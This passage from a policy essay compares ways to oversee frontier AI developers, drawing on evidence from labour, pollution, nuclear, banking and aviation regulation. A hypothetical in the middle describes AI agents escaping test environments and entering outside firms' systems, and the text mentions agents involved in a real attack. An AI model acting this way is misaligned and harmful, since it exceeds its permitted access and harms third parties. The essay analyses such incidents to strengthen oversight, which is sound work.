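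### Do complaints lead inspectors to the right places?

A regulator that relies on complaints will inspect where people complain, which may not be where the danger is. In *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, the economist David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared complaints with working conditions across American industries. They found that conditions explained a relatively small part of the complaint activity under the main federal laws on wages and workplace safety. For overtime pay, they found no correlation between how often an industry's employers broke the rules and how often its workers complained. They estimated about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

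A recent survey of shop and restaurant workers helps explain the gap. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) found that 38% had experienced labour standards violations. Only 26.5% of those workers complained to anyone, mostly to their managers, and 1.4% told a state or federal agency. Weil and colleagues attribute the silence to fear of retaliation. Union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government, though unionised workplaces may differ in other ways too.

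The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024) reports that more than 22% of American workers say they wouldn't report unsafe conditions because they fear retaliation. It describes a proposal by the legal scholar Daiquiri Steele to rely more on regular checks that don't depend on a complaint.

AI engineers are much better paid than restaurant workers but can also lose far more by speaking out, so a regulator shouldn't take their silence as a sign of safety. Complaints might also come mainly from companies where staff feel safe making them, so a regulator that relied only on complaints could focus on the most open developer and neglect the most secretive.

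When complaints do come in, they lead inspectors to serious problems about as well as a regulator's own plans do. GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies*, a 2004 study by Congress's audit office, compared OSHA's inspections after complaints with those the agency had planned at dangerous sites.

| | After a complaint | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, fiscal years 2000–2001 | 17,478 | 41,932 |
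| Share that found a serious violation | 50% | 46% |
| Average time per inspection, fiscal years 2000–2002 | 29.7 hours | 18.1 hours |

On these figures, inspectors found a serious violation at about 1.7 sites per 100 hours of complaint inspections and 2.6 per 100 hours of planned ones. The comparison is rough because complaints more often concerned health hazards, which take longer to investigate since inspectors have to collect and test samples.

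*Greasing the Squeaky Wheel* (Smith, 1986) found that the success rates were also close to each other for safety inspections in 1977–79. It also found that unionised workers didn't use complaints as a bargaining tactic, which is one of the abuses employers tend to worry about.

Planned inspections and inspections prompted by complaints turned up somewhat different hazards. Poor protection against falls was the second most common violation in planned inspections but only the 25th in complaint inspections. Missing protective equipment ranked 26th in planned inspections and sixth in complaint inspections. A regulator that used only one method would have missed a lot of what the other found.

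GAO also found that industries with more injuries tended to have more complaint inspections. This need not contradict Weil and Pyles, because a real correlation can still leave most of the variation unexplained. In 2001, for example, air transport had the highest injury rate of any industry but relatively few complaint inspections.

A regulator can't use the 50% success rate to estimate how many complaints about AI would be sound. A warehouse worker can see that a forklift has no brakes, but an engineer who sees something odd in a training run may not know whether it is dangerous. The case for using both methods still applies, since staff will report some hazards and overlook others.

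Planned inspections may also do more to change the behaviour of other companies. Weil found that the Labor Department's planned investigations of American fast-food restaurants improved compliance at neighbouring outlets more than its investigations of complaints did. The department publicised the planned investigations but treated a complaint as a matter between itself and the employer.

### Public and private complaints in China

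*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in China that tested how much publicity matters. The country's largest polluters must run monitors that report their emissions, and the government publishes the readings, so anyone can see when a factory breaks the limit. The experiment randomly assigned offending firms to groups. Volunteers complained about some firms privately and about others in public posts on Weibo, a social network, and left a comparison group alone.

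In China, public complaints to the regulator about polluting firms cut the firms' later violations by roughly 60%, while private complaints had only a marginal effect, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. When the researchers gave some of the posts extra likes and shares, regulators became 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site. Pollution didn't rise at the comparison firms, so regulators weren't simply moving their effort from one factory to another.

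In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024, the economists suggest that public complaints made regulators focus less on promoting economic growth and more on avoiding public anger about pollution. An AI regulator may feel similar pressure to protect a fast-growing industry, so letting the public see which complaints it has received and whether it acted on them could help.

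The rest of the experiment would be hard to copy. The volunteers could point to an official reading and a legal limit, and anyone could check that they were right. People with good evidence about an AI developer usually got it inside the company and can't post it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator could come closer by announcing that the company had refused to share its incident records, as Transluce's terms with OpenAI would allow.

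### The four arrangements side by side

The table compares the usual terms of each arrangement. The last column is partly hypothetical for frontier AI, because the European Commission's powers are new and California's SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors.

| | Embedded evaluation | Whistleblowing | Complaint-driven inspection | Scheduled inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An agreement with the developer | An employee who notices a problem | A report to an authority | A plan or a random draw |
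| Who chooses the examiner | Usually the developer | Nobody | The authority | The authority |
| Power to compel evidence | None | None | Yes, within limits set by law | Yes, within limits set by law |
| Expertise | High, but in few people | Deep knowledge of the employee's own work | Varies, and often thin on AI | Varies, but inspectors can prepare |
| Speed | Days to months, once the developer agrees | Immediate, if the employee dares to speak | Days for a simple case, months or years if the company fights | Depends on the date of the next visit |
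| Publication | Subject to the developer's redactions | Possible, at the employee's own legal risk | Often only when the authority brings a case | As the law provides, so reports could be routine |
| Power to order a change | None | None | Yes, directly or through a court | Yes, directly or through a court |

Evaluators clearly have more expertise than officials, but even they can't reliably predict what a model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings tested. Evaluators' findings are more reliable when they examine what has already happened, and officials can do some of that work too.

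### A developer with undisclosed incidents

Suppose a developer's internal log lists 60 escapes by agents from their test environments, and the company has disclosed 20. In two of the 40 undisclosed cases, agents entered the systems of outside firms that never noticed. These numbers are invented, but California makes a similar allegation against OpenAI.

An **embedded evaluator** could find all 40 incidents in a day if its agreement covered the incident log. If the agreement covered a single training run, the evaluator would see only that run's incidents and might assume the company had been open about the rest.

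Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around a developer's safety claims, as Apollo is doing at OpenAI. This would help, because if the developer had to claim in writing that it had disclosed every escape, the evaluator would have a reason to ask for the whole log, and the developer would look bad if it refused. The public might still not hear about the two break-ins, because the developer could redact them, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence in November.

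A **whistleblower** would have to know both that an agent had escaped and that the company had not reported it. The engineer who repaired the test environment may know about five escapes and assume that the lawyers reported them. A lawyer may know what the company disclosed without realising that "unexpected outbound traffic" in the log means that an agent broke into another firm. Companies have good reasons to divide work this way, but as a result few people know both facts.

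If the engineer did complain, an official carrying out a **complaint-driven inspection** could demand the records of those five escapes, and a good official would ask for the entire log. The company might fight a broad request or answer it slowly, but a narrow one could leave the other 35 escapes hidden, including the two that matter most. If nobody complained, the official would have no reason to ask for any records.

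Scheduled inspection would work best here. An inspector could ask each developer for its full log every three months and compare it with what the company had told the public and the authorities. She would find the 40 missing incidents without a tip or much knowledge of AI, but she would need expert help to identify the two serious ones. An incident would also go unchecked for about six weeks on average and up to three months, which is a long time if the agents are still running.

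All four would struggle to find an escape that the company never noticed. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim publicly disclosed it. Evaluators and inspectors could look for such cases by searching a sample of the raw network records instead of relying on the incident log. A company might respond to inspections by logging fewer incidents, so the penalty for leaving an incident out should be much larger than any penalty for an incident it logs.

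### How fear weakens more than one channel

Suppose that an evaluator has a 50% chance of finding a certain problem and an employee has a 30% chance of reporting it. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them brings it to light is

**1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65**

Now suppose the company dismisses someone for talking to outsiders. The employee's chance of reporting the problem falls to 10%. The evaluator's chance falls to 30%, because staff offer fewer tips and answer questions more carefully. The combined chance is then

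**1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.37**

The evaluator's contract and the whistleblower law haven't changed, but the problem will now probably stay hidden. Anyone who judges the two separately could easily miss this.

Inspectors who can compel records depend less on whether staff are willing to talk. If a scheduled inspection had an independent 40% chance of finding the same problem, the combined chance of finding it would be 79% before the dismissal and 62% after it. Inspection would add 14 percentage points when staff felt free to talk and 25 when they were afraid.

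The assumption of independence makes these figures too optimistic. Suppose the company fails to notice 30% of problems, and neither the evaluator nor the employee can find those. The evaluator and employee could still have overall chances of 50% and 30%, but their combined chance would be about 59% instead of 65%, because both would miss the same cases. A new channel therefore adds most when it uses different evidence, such as reports from outside victims.

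### Evaluators with a duty to tell a regulator

A law could require evaluators to report serious findings to a regulator, whatever their contracts said. Evaluators will often be the first outsiders to know about such findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks developers to let embedded evaluators assess significant incidents of real-world harm, as well as models and safety practices.

American financial auditors have had a duty of this kind since 1995. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act at a listed company must tell its managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission its report,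 even if it also resigns. Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what that report says.

This sequence would suit AI quite well, because it lets the company fix the problem without letting it suppress the finding. The law would need a short list of reportable facts, such as an agent entering a third party's systems or a developer making a false public claim about its safeguards. If evaluators had to report every vague worry, the company's staff would be much less candid with them, and the regulator would get more reports than it could read.

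The duty could also backfire if evaluation stayed voluntary. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit its four assessors. A developer that expected evaluators to report it could stop inviting them, so lawmakers would need to make outside evaluation compulsory at the same time.

Aviation shows why it matters who employs the people who have a duty to a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees carry out some of its certification work on Boeing's aircraft. In 2016, these employees had a duty to the regulator, but Boeing controlled their careers. Boeing surveyed them that year, and congressional investigators published the results after two 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. Among those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

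### Regulators who hire evaluators

A regulator can avoid this problem by hiring the evaluators itself. British financial regulators can order a review of a company by a "skilled person", usually from an accounting or consulting firm. The regulators can choose the reviewer and make the company pay. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

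An evaluator hired this way would have the backing of an authority that can demand documents, and it wouldn't need to please the developer to get the next contract. The regulator would get specialists it couldn't afford to employ all year.

Few organisations can do this work, so METR could be examining a developer for a regulator while asking the same company for voluntary access to another model. A rule against doing both within a year or two would remove the conflict, but it would make the shortage worse. For now, it might be enough for evaluators to use separate teams for the two kinds of work and publish which developers they do both for. Once there are more evaluators, regulators could be stricter.

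### Resident inspectors

Nuclear plants and large banks have government inspectors who work on site for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. Operators must give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

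The law gives nuclear inspectors access very close to what Amodei and Altman promised evaluators. A resident inspector at an AI developer could insist on that access and walk into a meeting that an evaluator would have to ask to attend.

Resident inspectors also learn what is normal. An inspector who had seen the alerts every day for months would have a good idea whether an odd one was routine, while an official who visited twice a year would have trouble telling.

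But inspectors can be on site and still miss a serious hazard. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had influenced the decision.

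Banking supervisors have sometimes found problems and then failed to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. To avoid similar delays, AI inspectors would need a deadline after which an unresolved warning went automatically to someone with the power to stop a training run.

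### Do regulators know enough about AI?

Many of the people who understand frontier training are employees of the companies that regulators would inspect, and regulators can't match what those companies pay. An inspector who doesn't understand a training run may accept a bad explanation or demand an expensive change that doesn't improve safety.

This is a serious objection to letting officials judge technical questions alone, but much of the work is less technical. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Its example is whether a company's monitors cover every use of its models. Officials have checked similar things in other industries for decades. They can ask who may stop a run, look up how long the last stop took and see whether the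 company followed its own rules.

Governments already have some experts for the harder questions at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. An authority with legal powers could borrow their staff for an inspection, which would be much quicker than training its own. The institutes might then lose some of the developers' goodwill that gets them early access to models, so governments would be wise to give them a legal right to that access first.

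New York's RAISE Act sets up an office to oversee frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The department's officials know how to question a company that understands its business better than they do, but they will have to learn about AI.

### Would the industry capture its inspectors?

Regulatory capture means an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Inspectors may hope for jobs at the company or start to share its view of what is reasonable. The danger is greatest for resident inspectors, who see the company's staff every day and may rarely meet the people whom an accident would hurt. The NRC has tried to limit this danger by moving its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years.

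Banking offers unusually good evidence of how much the choice of regulator matters, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule and under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank's rating. It found no support for the idea that state officials were more lenient because they wanted jobs in the industry. The gap seemed to come mostly from their greater concern for the local economy.

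California could face the same temptation, because so many AI companies and their highly paid staff pay taxes there. Its lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that it can resist, but suing after a famous incident takes less resolve than quietly ordering a healthy company to delay a product. Alternating between state and federal inspectors, or between American and European ones, would make it easier to notice when one had become too lenient.

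A developer has even more influence over evaluators it chooses itself than over a regulator, so the risk of regulatory capture isn't a reason to prefer the present system. Evaluators and whistleblowers can also continue to work alongside a regulator. If an evaluator or employee reveals a serious problem after an inspector has given the developer a clean report, the public has reason to question the inspector as well as the developer.
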